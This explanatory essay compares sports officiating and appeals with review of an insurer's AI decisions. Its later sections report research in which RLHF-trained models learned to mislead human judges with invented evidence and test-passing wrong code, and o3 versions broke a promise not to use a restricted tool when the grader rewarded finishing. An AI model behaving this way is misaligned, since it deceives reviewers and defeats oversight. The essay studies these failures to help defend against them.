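Overall, the study found no sign that officials took less care when they expected a machine to catch their mistakes, which is a common worry. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the rate of wrong first calls was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, a difference that could be due to chance. But on serves within 20 mm of the line, officials' error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%.

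Lee and colleagues also found clearer evidence that baseball umpires briefly enlarged the strike zone they called after the system changed a ball to a strike (p = 0.014) than that they shrank it after the opposite correction (p = 0.145). The other edges of the zone didn't clearly move, and calls near the corrected edge became no more consistent. Being overruled seems to have changed where umpires placed the edge of the zone without helping them see the pitch better.

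When one side is more likely to challenge decisions, that imbalance may matter as much as being overruled. Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 baseball study by Michopoulos and others, in which umpires' standards shifted within games when the threat of challenges was greater from one side. Many AI review systems have this imbalance. An insurer's customers appeal when it refuses a claim but seldom complain when it pays too much, so reviewers who dislike being overruled have a reason to approve doubtful claims. The pressure can also make decisions stricter. In Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024), David Almog gives the hypothetical example of a judge who releases fewer defendants because an algorithm might overrule a release.

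### What review is worth once officials react

An organisation deciding whether to pay for a review system might estimate how many of its present errors the system would correct. That estimate assumes people will make the same first calls as before. The next table gives the tennis figures per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line, without adjusting for differences between matches.

| | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls | Total |
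|---|---|---|---|
| First calls without challenges | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.89 |
| First calls with challenges | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.46 |
| Corrected after a challenge | 2.09 | 1.35 | 3.45 |
| Left uncorrected | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |

Players' challenges corrected 33.8% of the mistaken "in" calls and 21.6% of the mistaken "out" calls, so most errors stood. But officials also made fewer errors once their calls could be reviewed. If they had called as before, review would have removed 3.68 errors per 100 calls. The actual reduction was about 4.9. If every error does equal harm and corrections cost nothing, this justifies spending about 32% more on the system than if officials' calls had stayed the same.

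Officials made more mistaken "in" calls than mistaken "out" calls, so the answer changes if mistaken "in" calls do more harm. If a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times the harm of a mistaken "out" call, the simple calculation overstates the value of review.

Almog and colleagues give an example in which the system costs $50,000 a week for each tennis court, a mistaken "out" call costs $400 and a mistaken "in" call costs $4,000. The system is worth buying according to the simple calculation, but not according to the one that includes officials' reactions. The dollar losses are illustrative, but a hospital or a court of law could face a similar choice, since missing a disease and treating a healthy patient aren't equally harmful.

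### Deadlines and the Jordan Chiles case

A right to challenge usually needs a deadline, because other people rely on the result. At the 2024 Olympics, a bronze medal in gymnastics depended on a few seconds in the timing of a challenge. The American Jordan Chiles performed last in the women's floor final and scored 13.666, behind Ana Bărbosu and Sabrina Maneca-Voinea of Romania, who both had 13.700. Her coach asked for a review of the difficulty score, and the judges raised it by 0.1, which moved her from fifth place to third.

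The rules gave the last gymnast's team one minute after the score appeared to make this request. The Romanian side took the case to CAS, the sports arbitration court, which found that the coach had asked four seconds too late. CAS restored the original score, and the International Olympic Committee gave the medal to Bărbosu.

USA Gymnastics then produced a video that it said showed the coach first asking after 47 seconds. CAS replied that its rules didn't let it reopen the award. Chiles appealed to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which can review CAS awards. In January 2026, the court sent the case back to CAS because the recording might change the result. This did not return the medal to Chiles, and the dispute had by then lasted more than 17 months.

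The officials at the event had treated the request as valid, but CAS found that FIG had no arrangement for checking the deadline on the spot. An automatic record of when the request was made, and an immediate decision on whether it was in time, would have settled the question before anyone celebrated a medal.

CAS also rejected a complaint that Maneca-Voinea had wrongly lost 0.1 points for stepping out of bounds. Without that penalty she would have scored 13.800, more than Chiles received even after the successful review. The process spent months on whether one request was on time, but left in place a disputed penalty that could also have decided the medal.

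An insurer should likewise record when an appeal arrives and tell the customer at once whether it is in time. If the insurer accepts a late appeal, it shouldn't use the delay against the customer after deciding the case. The deadline should suit the task. One minute may be enough for a coach watching the scoreboard, but a sick person may need months to obtain medical records. Deadlines should have an exception for important evidence that the person could not reasonably have produced earlier.

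### Appeals against decisions made with AI

Published figures on insurance appeals seldom separate decisions made with AI from other decisions, but they show that few people appeal. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found that insurers on the federal marketplace denied 19% of claims for in-network care in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of those denials, and insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials.

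Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. Its insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023, according to KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals at least partly succeeded.

The share of all denials that were wrong is probably much lower than that four-in-five success rate. The inspector general of the US health department had experts review a random sample of Medicare Advantage denials from one week in June 2019. In 13% of the denied requests for advance approval, the care met Medicare's coverage rules. The two figures come from different years, and some appeals succeed because a doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, but the gap is still much too large to use one rate as an estimate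 of the other.

A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth relies on such an estimate. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used an AI tool called nH Predict to cut short patients' care after they left hospital, and that the tool has an error rate of 90%. They base this figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, the 90% comes from a tiny group of people who chose to appeal, and is weak evidence of the error rate for everyone else.

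UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In 2025, a federal judge let the plaintiffs' contract claims proceed and dismissed several others, without deciding whether the tool had made mistakes.

A US Senate subcommittee, by contrast, drew on UnitedHealthcare's own data when it reported in 2024 that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This does not establish that AI caused the increase or that the extra denials were wrong.

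Content removal provides more direct evidence about automation. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, YouTube had fewer human reviewers and relied more on automated systems, accepting that the systems would remove some videos by mistake. By the company's figures, appeals rose from 166,000 in the first quarter of 2020 to 325,000 in the second, and the number of videos it restored rose from 41,000 to 161,000. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore doubled, from about 25% to about 50%.

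This suggests that the automated systems made more mistakes, although YouTube had also put more staff on appeals. It doesn't show that half of all removals were wrong, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of the 11.4 million video removals in the second quarter. Some of those who didn't appeal were probably spammers who knew they had broken the rules, while others may have been innocent people who didn't think an appeal was worth the trouble.

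People also fail to appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, only about four in ten insured American adults knew they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Illness, poor English and lack of time can also make an appeal harder, and they have nothing to do with whether the original decision was right. An organisation that learns about its mistakes only from appeals will therefore learn more about those that affect confident, well-informed customers than about those that affect other people.

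### Free appeals, limited challenges and random audits

Suppose 2,000 of the hypothetical insurer's weekly decisions are refusals and 150 of those are wrong. The next table shows what happens if the insurer replaces a simple appeal form with a long one. It assumes that the insurer decides every appeal correctly.

| | Simple form | Long form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals from customers it wrongly refused | 15 | 10 |
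| Appeals from customers it rightly refused | 37 | 5 |
| Overturn rate | 29% | 67% |
| Wrong refusals left uncorrected | 135 | 140 |

The overturn rate more than doubles, although the first decisions are no worse. A manager who wanted a low overturn rate might go back to the simple form, which would help customers. But the manager could also lower the rate by rejecting good appeals, so neither a high nor a low rate is a good target.

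To find out how often its decisions are wrong, the insurer has to check some that nobody challenged. With the simple form, about 6.9% of the refusals that customers didn't appeal are wrong. A random sample of 200 of these refusals would contain about 14 wrong ones, and the 95% margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. Checking the sample would take 50 hours, at 15 minutes per refusal. Combining four weekly samples would halve the margin of error.

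The insurer should sample approvals too, because customers seldom report overpayments. When an audit finds a mistake that the AI is likely to have repeated, the insurer should search for other decisions with the same mistake and correct them without waiting for customers to appeal.

Baseball's limit on challenges would be unfair to most of these customers. Both teams start with the same number of challenges, know the rules and face dozens of calls in a game, so they can save a challenge for when it matters. A customer may make one claim in ten years and have no later decision to save a challenge for. A fee or a limit would deter people who are poor or unsure of themselves as well as people with weak cases. A first appeal should be free, with a simple form and a person who reads it.

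A limit on challenges makes more sense for those who deal with the insurer constantly. A repair company that disputes every reduced invoice could have a fixed number of challenges a month, with only unsuccessful ones counting toward the limit. The insurer could apply the same rule to the team that built its AI when that team objects to reviewers' rejections. The team would then have to choose the rejections it was most confident were wrong, rather than wear reviewers down by contesting all of them.

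The insurer also has to consider what happens to a reviewer after each kind of error. If reviewers have to meet with a manager when a refusal is overturned, but an overpayment found by an audit is only recorded in a spreadsheet, they will tend to approve doubtful claims, much as tennis officials came to call close balls in. The follow-up should be equally demanding for both kinds of error, and the insurer should track their rates separately.

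A later correction can't undo some mistakes. If the insurer wrongly refuses a claim for a bicycle, it can pay later with interest, but it can't give a patient back the weeks of treatment they missed. If it plans to stop paying for care that has already begun, it should keep paying until it decides the appeal.

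## Ruling on cases the rules did not foresee

An appeal can show that a decision broke a rule, but some cases fall outside the rules. A gymnast may invent a dismount that isn't in the Code of Points, or an insurer's AI may offer a customer something the rubric doesn't mention. Someone still has to decide, and people will expect the next similar case to come out the same way. Four contests handle this differently.

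| | Who decides | How fast | Does it bind later cases? | How other judges learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New gymnastics element | FIG's technical committee | Before the competition | Yes, until the committee revises the value | Newsletter and updated Code |
| Hypothetical cases in skating | The skating union | Before the season | In effect, until the rules change | Published handbook |
| Ruling in Magic: The Gathering | A floor judge, then the head judge | Usually minutes | No | Mostly word of mouth |
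| Judgement ruling in bridge | The director, after polling players | Often the same session | No | Selected appeals in casebooks |

### The value of a new dismount

At the US championships in August 2019, Simone Biles performed a new balance beam dismount with two somersaults and two twists. Its provisional value there was I, according to Balance Beam Situation's *Double-Twisting Double Tuck (Biles)*. An A element is worth 0.1 points and each later letter adds 0.1, so an I is worth 0.9. USA Gymnastics submitted the dismount to FIG for the world championships that October, and the women's technical committee rated it an H, worth 0.8. Katz (2019) reported in *Is Simone Biles’ new beam dismount too risky for others?* that many people had expected an I or a J.

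The argument for a higher value rested on similar elements. Balance Beam Situation compared what a second twist adds to the same double somersault on each apparatus.

| Apparatus | One twist | Two twists | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven bars | D | F | 0.2 |
| Floor | E | H | 0.3 |
| Beam | G | H | 0.1 |

FIG replied that the committee also considers risk, safety and the direction of the sport. It said that double somersaults off the beam carry added risk, including a landing on the neck, and that its decisions "are not based purely on one gymnast". Vyas (2019) reported for Reuters that the H was still one value above every other women's beam element.

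Safety is a good reason to discourage a dismount, but it doesn't explain the small increase very well. FIG said the risk exists with or without twists, so it also applied to the one-twist version, which was already rated G. Biles complained that nobody would try the dismount for an H, but the committee may have wanted to discourage attempts. Former Olympic champion Dominique Dawes thought the worry was misplaced because no one else could do the dismount.

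The committee used one number both to measure difficulty and to discourage imitation, so a later committee can't tell how much of the H reflects each. Publishing the difficulty value and the safety reduction separately would have been clearer. FIG also issued its explanation only on the eve of the competition, three days after Biles publicly attacked the decision.

Biles landed the dismount in Stuttgart, so it was named after her. After the committee met in November, FIG (2019) sent federations a newsletter with the year's new elements and updated tables. FIG still sends these newsletters. In February, FIG (2026) listed six new elements from 2025, with values from C to G, and asked federations to pass the newsletter on to coaches and judges.

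In the same newsletter, FIG gave directions on situations from 2025, as "guidelines for future performances with a similar execution". One concerns a double somersault off the uneven bars. For the somersault to count as stretched, the gymnast's body must stay straight for most of the way from horizontal, stomach down, to upside down. A stretched dismount is a D and a piked one, with the hips bent, is a C. FIG linked to videos so that judges could see the boundary.

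### Skating's answers to hypothetical cases

Skating officials try to answer hard questions before they come up in competition. Much of the ISU's *Judging System Handbook for Referees and Judges* (2025) consists of short imagined cases with answers. In one, a skater performs an excellent choreographic sequence, falls at the end and then strikes a closing pose. The technical panel first decides whether the fall was part of the sequence. If it was, the usual limit on grades for a fall applies, but a fall after the sequence doesn't lower its grade.

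Other answers depend on why something happened. A woman who starts a lift from two feet loses marks if that was a mistake, but not if it was part of a difficult entry. If music trouble or a fire alarm interrupts a programme, the marks for the whole performance shouldn't fall. Under another answer, when both partners in a pair fall on the same jump, the judge counts two serious errors, which limits each programme mark to 8.75.

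These answers are most useful when they show which fact decides the case, because a judge can then apply the same test to a case the writers didn't imagine. Many only name a deduction and its range, which helps less. The answers also go out of date, and some from 2025–26 about starting grades became wrong when the limits changed the next season. An insurer that collects model answers should record the rubric version for each one.

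### When a Magic judge may depart from policy

Magic: The Gathering is a trading card game with thousands of different cards, so players regularly get into situations that nobody planned for. A player with a problem calls a floor judge. According to the annotated tournament rules of Magic Judges, the player can appeal only after the floor judge finishes the ruling, and the head judge or a designated appeals judge makes the final decision. Play stops in the meantime, and judges should give the players extra time if a ruling takes more than a minute.

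Wizards of the Coast's *Magic Infraction Procedure Guide* (2024) lets only the head judge depart from the standard penalties and remedies. The head judge may do so in "significant and exceptional circumstances", such as a table collapsing, or when nothing in the guide's stated reasoning applies. A player's age, a player's inexperience and the round of the tournament don't count as exceptional circumstances. A head judge who departs from the guide should tell the players the standard penalty and why it didn't apply.

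The guide gives a practical reason for this strictness. An unhappy player can complain only about the policy if the judge followed the written procedure, but can suspect favouritism if the judge improvised a fairer result. The judge may also have missed a detail that makes the improvised result less fair than it looked.

Zwanger, in *A Guide to Not Deviating*, takes "exceptional" to mean something a judge sees perhaps once a year or less. Even then, a departure from the rule has to serve the rule's purpose. Marked card sleeves are normally an offence because a player can use them to identify the top card of the deck. Zwanger would let a blind player use sleeves with Braille, provided the player gains no such advantage. Zwanger would also excuse a player who arrived without a written list of their cards because the head judge had told them they didn't need one. But a player who was late because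 they didn't hear an announcement gets the usual penalty, since that happens all the time.

The once-a-year test works less well in a larger organisation. If each of the insurer's 30 reviewers sees a certain odd situation once a year, the insurer handles it 30 times a year. Each reviewer would treat it as a rare exception, and they might decide it differently without noticing. Reviewers therefore need a shared, searchable log of exceptions.

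Magic has no formal system of precedent, but Zwanger argues that every ruling sets a precedent anyway. Players remember the ruling, tell others and expect the same treatment later, but the detail that justified it often gets lost. Publishing the exception with its reason at least gives everyone the same version.

### Polling players in bridge

Bridge directors often have to decide a question that the rules could not settle in advance. Partners may exchange information only through their bids and the cards they play, but a player can also infer from a partner's long pause before a pass that the partner nearly bid. Under the 2017 Laws of Duplicate Bridge, the player must not then choose an action that the pause suggests over another "logical alternative". An alternative is logical if a significant proportion of similar players, using the same bidding methods, would seriously consider it and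 some might choose it.

To find out, the director shows the cards and the bidding to several players of about the same standard, without mentioning the pause, and asks what they would do and what else they would consider. This turns a vague question about what was reasonable into a factual one about what comparable players would do. It also keeps a director who is a much stronger player from holding a beginner to an expert's standard.

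A small poll can easily miss an alternative. If one in five comparable players would seriously consider passing, a poll of five has about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of finding none who would, and a poll of ten still has about an 11% chance. A director should therefore treat a poll as evidence, and the laws leave the ruling to the director's judgement.

The laws also let the director award a weighted score. If the pair would probably have reached one of two contracts, the director can give them, say, 60% of one result and 40% of the other. An insurer can sometimes do the same with an uncertain repair cost, but it has to either approve or deny an operation.

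A poll about one hand is little help in judging the next, so it makes a poor precedent, but the reasoning can still help other directors. The American Contract Bridge League has published casebooks of appeals from its national championships, with comments from experts who sometimes thought the ruling was wrong.

### Settling a case and changing a rule

Deciding today's case is a separate job from changing the rule for everyone. The case has to be decided quickly, by someone who may have little time to consider what else the decision affects. A rule change can wait until the people who will have to live with it have commented. The provisional difficulty rating of I for Biles's dismount let the US championships go ahead without committing FIG to that rating.

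ISU's *Technical Committees Terms of Reference* (2025) sort proposed rule changes by how much they would disrupt skaters:

- Changes with a large effect on choreography, music or training normally come once every four years, after the Winter Olympics.
- Changes that don't affect fair competition come once a year and apply from the following season.
- Urgent changes, such as those for skaters' safety, can go to an emergency meeting of the union's Council and apply as soon as the union publishes them.

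National federations submit proposals on a platform where they can see each other's submissions. The technical committee must respond with reasons, within three months for the most disruptive changes and one month for the others. It makes recommendations to the Council, which decides. If the committee rejects a proposal, the federation can take it to the Council with the support of nine others. A quarter of the federations can also force a debate at the union's congress.

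FIG's "clarifications" are hard to assign to either of the two jobs. They explain how to apply the existing Code, but a gymnast who trained to a looser idea of "stretched" could now lose 0.1 points. FIG gave more than three months' notice of new limits on yoga mats and other personal equipment, but the clarifications in the same newsletter have no start date. The insurer could check whether a clarification would have changed the outcome of several recent claims and, if so, give customers and reviewers the same notice as for a new rule.

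### Following the last decision or deciding afresh

Following earlier decisions makes outcomes predictable and stops a reviewer from treating two similar customers differently. It also saves work. But a mistake in the first case can spread to all the later ones.

Suppose the same new question will come up in 30 claims, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of answering it correctly. If reviewers decide each claim afresh and their errors are independent, about six of the 30 customers will get the wrong answer. If everyone follows the first reviewer, the expected number is still six, but either none or all 30 will get the wrong answer. So precedent alone makes the answers consistent without making them more accurate.

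The main advantage of following the first ruling in later cases is that the insurer can take more care over one decision than over 30. If three reviewers decide the first case by majority, they will be right about 90% of the time, and the expected number of wrong answers falls from six to about three. This takes three judgements instead of 30. There is still about a one-in-ten chance that all 30 customers get the wrong answer, but if each file records which ruling the reviewer followed, the insurer can find those claims and correct them.

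This works only if the later claims are alike. Reviewers under pressure will be tempted to stretch an old ruling to cover a case that differs in an important way, and customers will look for the most favourable ruling.

The collection can also become too large for anyone to use. If the insurer publishes five rulings a week, after five years it will have 1,300 rulings and about 844,000 pairs that might contradict each other. If each ruling expires after six months, only about 130 are in force at once, with about 8,400 pairs. But someone must then move the useful rulings into the rubric before they expire.

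### Using cases and interpretation to guide AI

AI researchers have borrowed the idea of precedent because written principles leave many cases unsettled. *Case Repositories*, a 2023 proposal by Feng, Chen and colleagues, starts with a few real questions in a field. Experts identify the details that would change the right answer, a language model writes variations on those details, and people then judge the resulting cases. In related work, Cheong and colleagues held workshops with 20 legal experts and found that whether an AI's answer to a legal question was appropriate depended on factors that a rule such as "do not give legal advice" leaves out: who was asking, the kind of question, what the AI could do and the wider social effects.

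Chen and Zhang tested the use of precedents in *Case Law Grounding* (2023). For each new case, their method finds similar past cases and a group's decisions on them, and the decision-maker considers which ones apply. On two tasks, both people and language models matched the group's decisions more often with precedents than with written guidelines alone. They measured agreement with the group, so the method would reproduce a group's prejudices as accurately as its good judgment.

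Lawyers also interpret unclear rules by agreed methods. He, Nadeem and colleagues applied this to AI in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), using 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. They rewrote ambiguous rules, much as a regulator would, and separately gave AI judges instructions for interpreting the rules, like those courts follow. Both methods made a panel of AI judges agree more often. The judges could still be agreeing on the same misreading, so an insurer using either method should also check some answers against human rulings.

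Disagreement between AI models can help find cases that a rule doesn't settle. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models scenarios in which two stated values conflict. The models behaved very differently in more than 70,000 of them, and these disagreements were a good predictor of contradictions or gaps in the developers' written guidelines. The insurer could run some claims through several models and send the ones they disagree on to its rubric writers. This method would still miss gaps that all the models fill in the same way.

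Developers now publish some of the guidelines. OpenAI's Model Spec combines general principles with example requests and better and worse answers to them. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on explaining reasons, so that a model can work out what to do in a new situation, but it keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. This approach is looser than Magic's, where even an experienced judge must leave departures from the guidelines to the head judge. OpenAI's examples resemble skating's hypothetical cases more than a court's precedents, because OpenAI wrote them to illustrate its principles rather than to record rulings on disputed outputs.

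### From a novel draft to a published ruling

Suppose a pipe bursts at two in the morning, and the hypothetical insurer's chat assistant tells the customer how to fit a repair clamp. The customer fits it and claims for the damage. The AI's draft pays $40 for the clamp and $120 for two hours of the customer's labour. The policy covers repairs "by a qualified plumber", and neither the rubric nor any ruling in force mentions customers who do the work themselves.

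1. **Monday morning.** The reviewer marks the draft as a new case, notes the closest policy clause and records an opinion, which is to refuse the labour. Nobody doubts the $40, so the insurer pays it at once.
2. **Monday afternoon.** The head reviewer checks that no existing ruling applies and sets a deadline of Wednesday evening.
3. **Tuesday.** Five qualified reviewers answer separately. They see the claim and the chat record, but not the AI's draft or the first reviewer's opinion. Four would pay for the labour, and one would refuse because customers could exaggerate their hours.
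4. **Wednesday.** The head reviewer decides to pay the $120. The clause is there to get pipes repaired competently at a reasonable cost, and the customer followed the insurer's own instructions. This decision settles only this claim, and the customer receives the reasons and can still appeal.
5. **Within ten working days.** The person who maintains the rubric decides whether the ruling should guide other claims. If so, every reviewer receives it with a number, the facts, the reason, the objection about exaggerated hours and an expiry date six months away.

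If the head reviewer misses the Wednesday deadline, the insurer pays the $120, because a small overpayment does less harm than a long wait. A payment made by default doesn't count as a precedent. For a $50,000 claim, the insurer should give the decision to another senior reviewer instead of paying automatically.

The published ruling should also state its limits. It applies when the insurer's assistant recommended the repair, and it does not settle claims from customers who decided to fix the pipe without advice or who paid a neighbour to do it. A reviewer who thinks the ruling gives a bad result on a similar claim takes that claim to the head reviewer. The skating union keeps dissent within its technical committees confidential, but the insurer has a good reason to publish the objection, since reviewers who read it will know to look closely at the hours claimed.

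When the insurer publishes the ruling, it should also search for earlier customers whom reviewers refused on the same facts. When the six months end, the rubric's maintainer must add the ruling to the rubric, renew it with a new date or let it lapse. If the policy wording changes before then, the maintainer should make that choice sooner. If an appeal shows that the ruling was wrong, the insurer withdraws it and uses the ruling's number to find every claim it affected.

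If one draft in 1,000 raises a new question, the insurer will have ten such questions a week. Polling five people for 15 minutes on each would take 12.5 hours, a small addition to its 1,000 hours of reading.

Refusing to pay for the labour would be a poor way to stop customers from repairing pipes in the middle of the night, even if they shouldn't be doing it, because they would learn of the refusal only after the repair. The insurer should instead change the assistant's instructions and decide the claim on its merits.

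## Stopping competitors and AI systems from gaming reviewers

Gaming is winning a reviewer's approval other than by doing the task well. A reviewer who knows the rules and applies them honestly can still decide wrongly because someone has made the case look better than it is. This differs from vote trading and marking to the average, where judges have their own reasons to give inaccurate marks.

### How competitors influence honest officials

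Baseball offers a closely measured example of gaming, called framing. The catcher receives a pitch near the edge of the strike zone in a way that makes the umpire more likely to call a strike, for example by moving the glove slightly towards the zone. Wang and colleagues note that people in baseball value framing as an art, although outsiders may see it as cheating.

MLB's glossary page *Catcher Framing* values each extra strike at 0.125 runs. By its figures, Patrick Bailey of the San Francisco Giants saved his team 25 runs through framing in 2025, while the worst framer, Edgar Quero of the Chicago White Sox, lost his team 13. Ten runs are worth roughly one win, so the 38-run difference is worth almost four wins in a 162-game season.

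The exact size of the effect depends on the statistical model. Twenty-five runs would be 200 extra strikes, but Sports Info Solutions' *Stat of the Week* (2025) credited Bailey with only 120 more than expected. Both estimates rank him first, and in the second his closest rivals had 79. Framing was already valuable in 2014. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Pitch Framing* (2017) cites an estimate that Jonathan Lucroy's framing that year was worth about two wins, or $14 million.

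Footballers do something similar when they fall dramatically after slight contact. Under the laws of the game, pretending to have been fouled is a yellow-card offence called "simulation". Its effect is harder to measure than that of framing, because no instrument can determine whether a challenge deserved a free kick. Players also have a fairly honest reason to exaggerate, since a referee may overlook a real foul if the victim stays upright.

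Other competitors build their performance around the scoring table without deceiving anyone. Figure skating used to give a 10% bonus for jumps in the second half of a programme, when skaters are tired. Alina Zagitova put all her jumps there and won the 2018 Olympic title. Judges had seen exactly what she did, so better judging would have changed nothing, and the skating union had to change the rule. It limited the bonus to the last jump in the short programme and the last three in the free skate.

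### What challenges did to framing

Framing lost some of its value when players gained the right to challenge calls in 2026. Early that season, TSN's *What we've learned so far about ABS* (2026) reported that the 30 best framers were saving 0.565 runs per 100 innings, nearly 20% less than the 0.704 saved by the top 30 in 2025.

But umpires had already become harder to fool. Every major-league catcher throws right-handed and wears the glove on the left hand, which makes framing easiest on pitches low and away from a left-handed batter. According to *Lefty batters are dominating in 2026. Here’s why* (2026), umpires wrongly called strikes there on 2.7% of all pitches to left-handers in 2010, 0.5% in 2025 and 0.4% in 2026. Most of the improvement came before the first regular-season challenge, as it did for strikes called just outside the zone overall.

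Framing statistics for 2026 can also overstate what framing achieves, because Baseball Savant bases a catcher's framing value on the umpire's first call and counts any later correction separately. A catcher who gets a ball called a strike keeps the credit even if the batter successfully challenges the call.

The challenge system also rewards the more useful skill of knowing where the pitch really went. Porat-Gibsh (2026), in *The Baseball Playoffs are Here. Which Catchers Just Lost Their Secret Weapon?*, compared the main catchers of 12 leading teams. J.T. Realmuto's framing lost Philadelphia about 0.2 runs, but he had the best record on challenges. Austin Wells of the New York Yankees saved the most runs by framing, 6.57, and also won 63% of his challenges.

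Korea's league went further and had the machine call every pitch. The cameras track the ball, so moving the glove doesn't help the catcher. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* reports that a catcher one standard deviation better than average at framing gained about 4.5 runs a season before the change and 0.7 after it, and concludes that the advantage effectively disappeared.

Under MLB's system, by contrast, a catcher may now have to persuade both the umpire and the batter, who decides whether to challenge. Wang and colleagues report an argument that this could make framing more important. An AI that writes a convincing refusal of an insurance claim could similarly persuade first the reviewer and then the customer, who might otherwise have appealed.

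### Why training on approval makes the problem worse

A catcher learns to frame pitches over years of games. An AI developer can test answers against raters' preferences far more often, because a model that predicts those preferences can score answers without waiting for a person. Each round of training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, whether they scored well because they were right or because they were persuasive. Training can therefore produce misleading answers without anyone intending to deceive.

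The difference matters most on questions the model can't answer. If raters approve 90% of correct answers, 60% of persuasive wrong ones and 20% of clumsy wrong ones, training favours correct answers when the model can find them. Otherwise it favours persuasive wrong answers, because raters approve them three times as often as clumsy ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two small models with about seven billion parameters each, very weak by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote computer programs. They asked people to judge 250 outputs that each model produced before it was trained on approval and 250 that it produced afterwards.

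For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once on ratings of similar answers and once on general preferences between chatbots' answers.

| Training | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
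|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | Up 18.3 percentage points |

The share of outputs that were correct barely changed. In the first reading experiment, people's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model produced code that was harder to read and could pass simple tests even when it was wrong.

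In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues lacked enough human ratings to train on, so they substituted a reward for programs that passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. It correlated with human judgements at 0.59, almost as closely as two humans' judgements correlated with each other (0.63). The time limits also made the judges' work harder, but an insurer's reviewers have only a few minutes too.

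An organisation could easily miss such a change. Suppose the hypothetical insurer's reviewers approve 95% of its 9,600 correct weekly drafts and 20% of the 400 wrong ones. If training the AI on their approvals raised the approval rate for wrong drafts by 24 percentage points, as in the first reading experiment, reviewers would approve 176 wrong drafts a week instead of 80. But the overall approval rate would rise only from 92% to 93%, which a manager might take for a small improvement in the AI.

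### Models that act on what the grader rewards

A model can learn a persuasive style without representing the person or program that grades it. Newer research examines whether models also adjust their behaviour to what they have learned about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developer wants, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

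The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the two conflict. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and papers in which the grader preferred one behaviour and the developer preferred the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. They then measured how often each copy showed the behaviour:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the developer prefers it

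Using two copies matters because documents can make a behaviour more common just by mentioning it. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but capable models often recognise that as a test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3, an older model, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these results:

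| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version would have seemed very honest to anyone who tested it only when it expected a reward for honesty. Its tendency to side with the grader on neutral choices of coding style also rose over the run, while its preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

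Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models whose habits they already knew. Training had taught one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, and its gap on one coding choice was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A second model, which had learned a weaker tendency to cheat, changed far less. The o3 results show that training for capability can increase reward-seeking, but they come from versions without safety training, so they don't measure how common it is in released products.

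Broader training may not stop a model from giving the answers it predicts the grader will reward. Developers usually correct a bad shortcut by adding cases where it gives the wrong result, but a model that correctly predicts the grader will score well on those cases too. Punishing the model for a bad answer may teach it only that this grader marks that answer down.

### Which defences still work

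Some of the defences that officiating bodies use against competitors who try to influence judges depend on the competitor not knowing who will judge. These defences are little help against a model that has learned what most reviewers have in common.

| Defence | Relies on not knowing the judge? | Still works against a model that has learned reviewers' average habits? |
|---|---|---|
| Late random draw | Yes | Hardly |
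| Rotation | Yes | Only if the next reviewer checks differently |
| Checking afterwards | No | Yes, with better evidence that stays out of training |
| Revising the scoring rules | No | Until the model adapts |
| Penalising deception | No | Only where someone detects it |

**Drawing judges at random shortly before a competition** leaves little time to lobby them or prepare for their particular tastes. The next table shows the chance that a trick succeeds when an insurer has 30 reviewers, assuming the trick always works on some of them and never on the others.

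| Who reviews the draft | Trick that works on 1 of 30 | Trick that works on 21 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer the competitor chooses | 100% | 100% |
| One drawn at random | 3% | 70% |
| Majority of three drawn at random | 0% | 79% |
| Three drawn at random, all must approve | 0% | 33% |

Assigning reviewers at random almost eliminates tricks that work on only one reviewer. It does much less against tricks that work on most people, and a majority vote makes those more likely to succeed, because most members of a typical panel will fall for them. Training a model on many raters' approval tends to produce tricks that work on most people. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the model misled people other than those whose ratings had trained it. Random assignment still prevents the insurer's own staff from choosing a lenient colleague as the reviewer.

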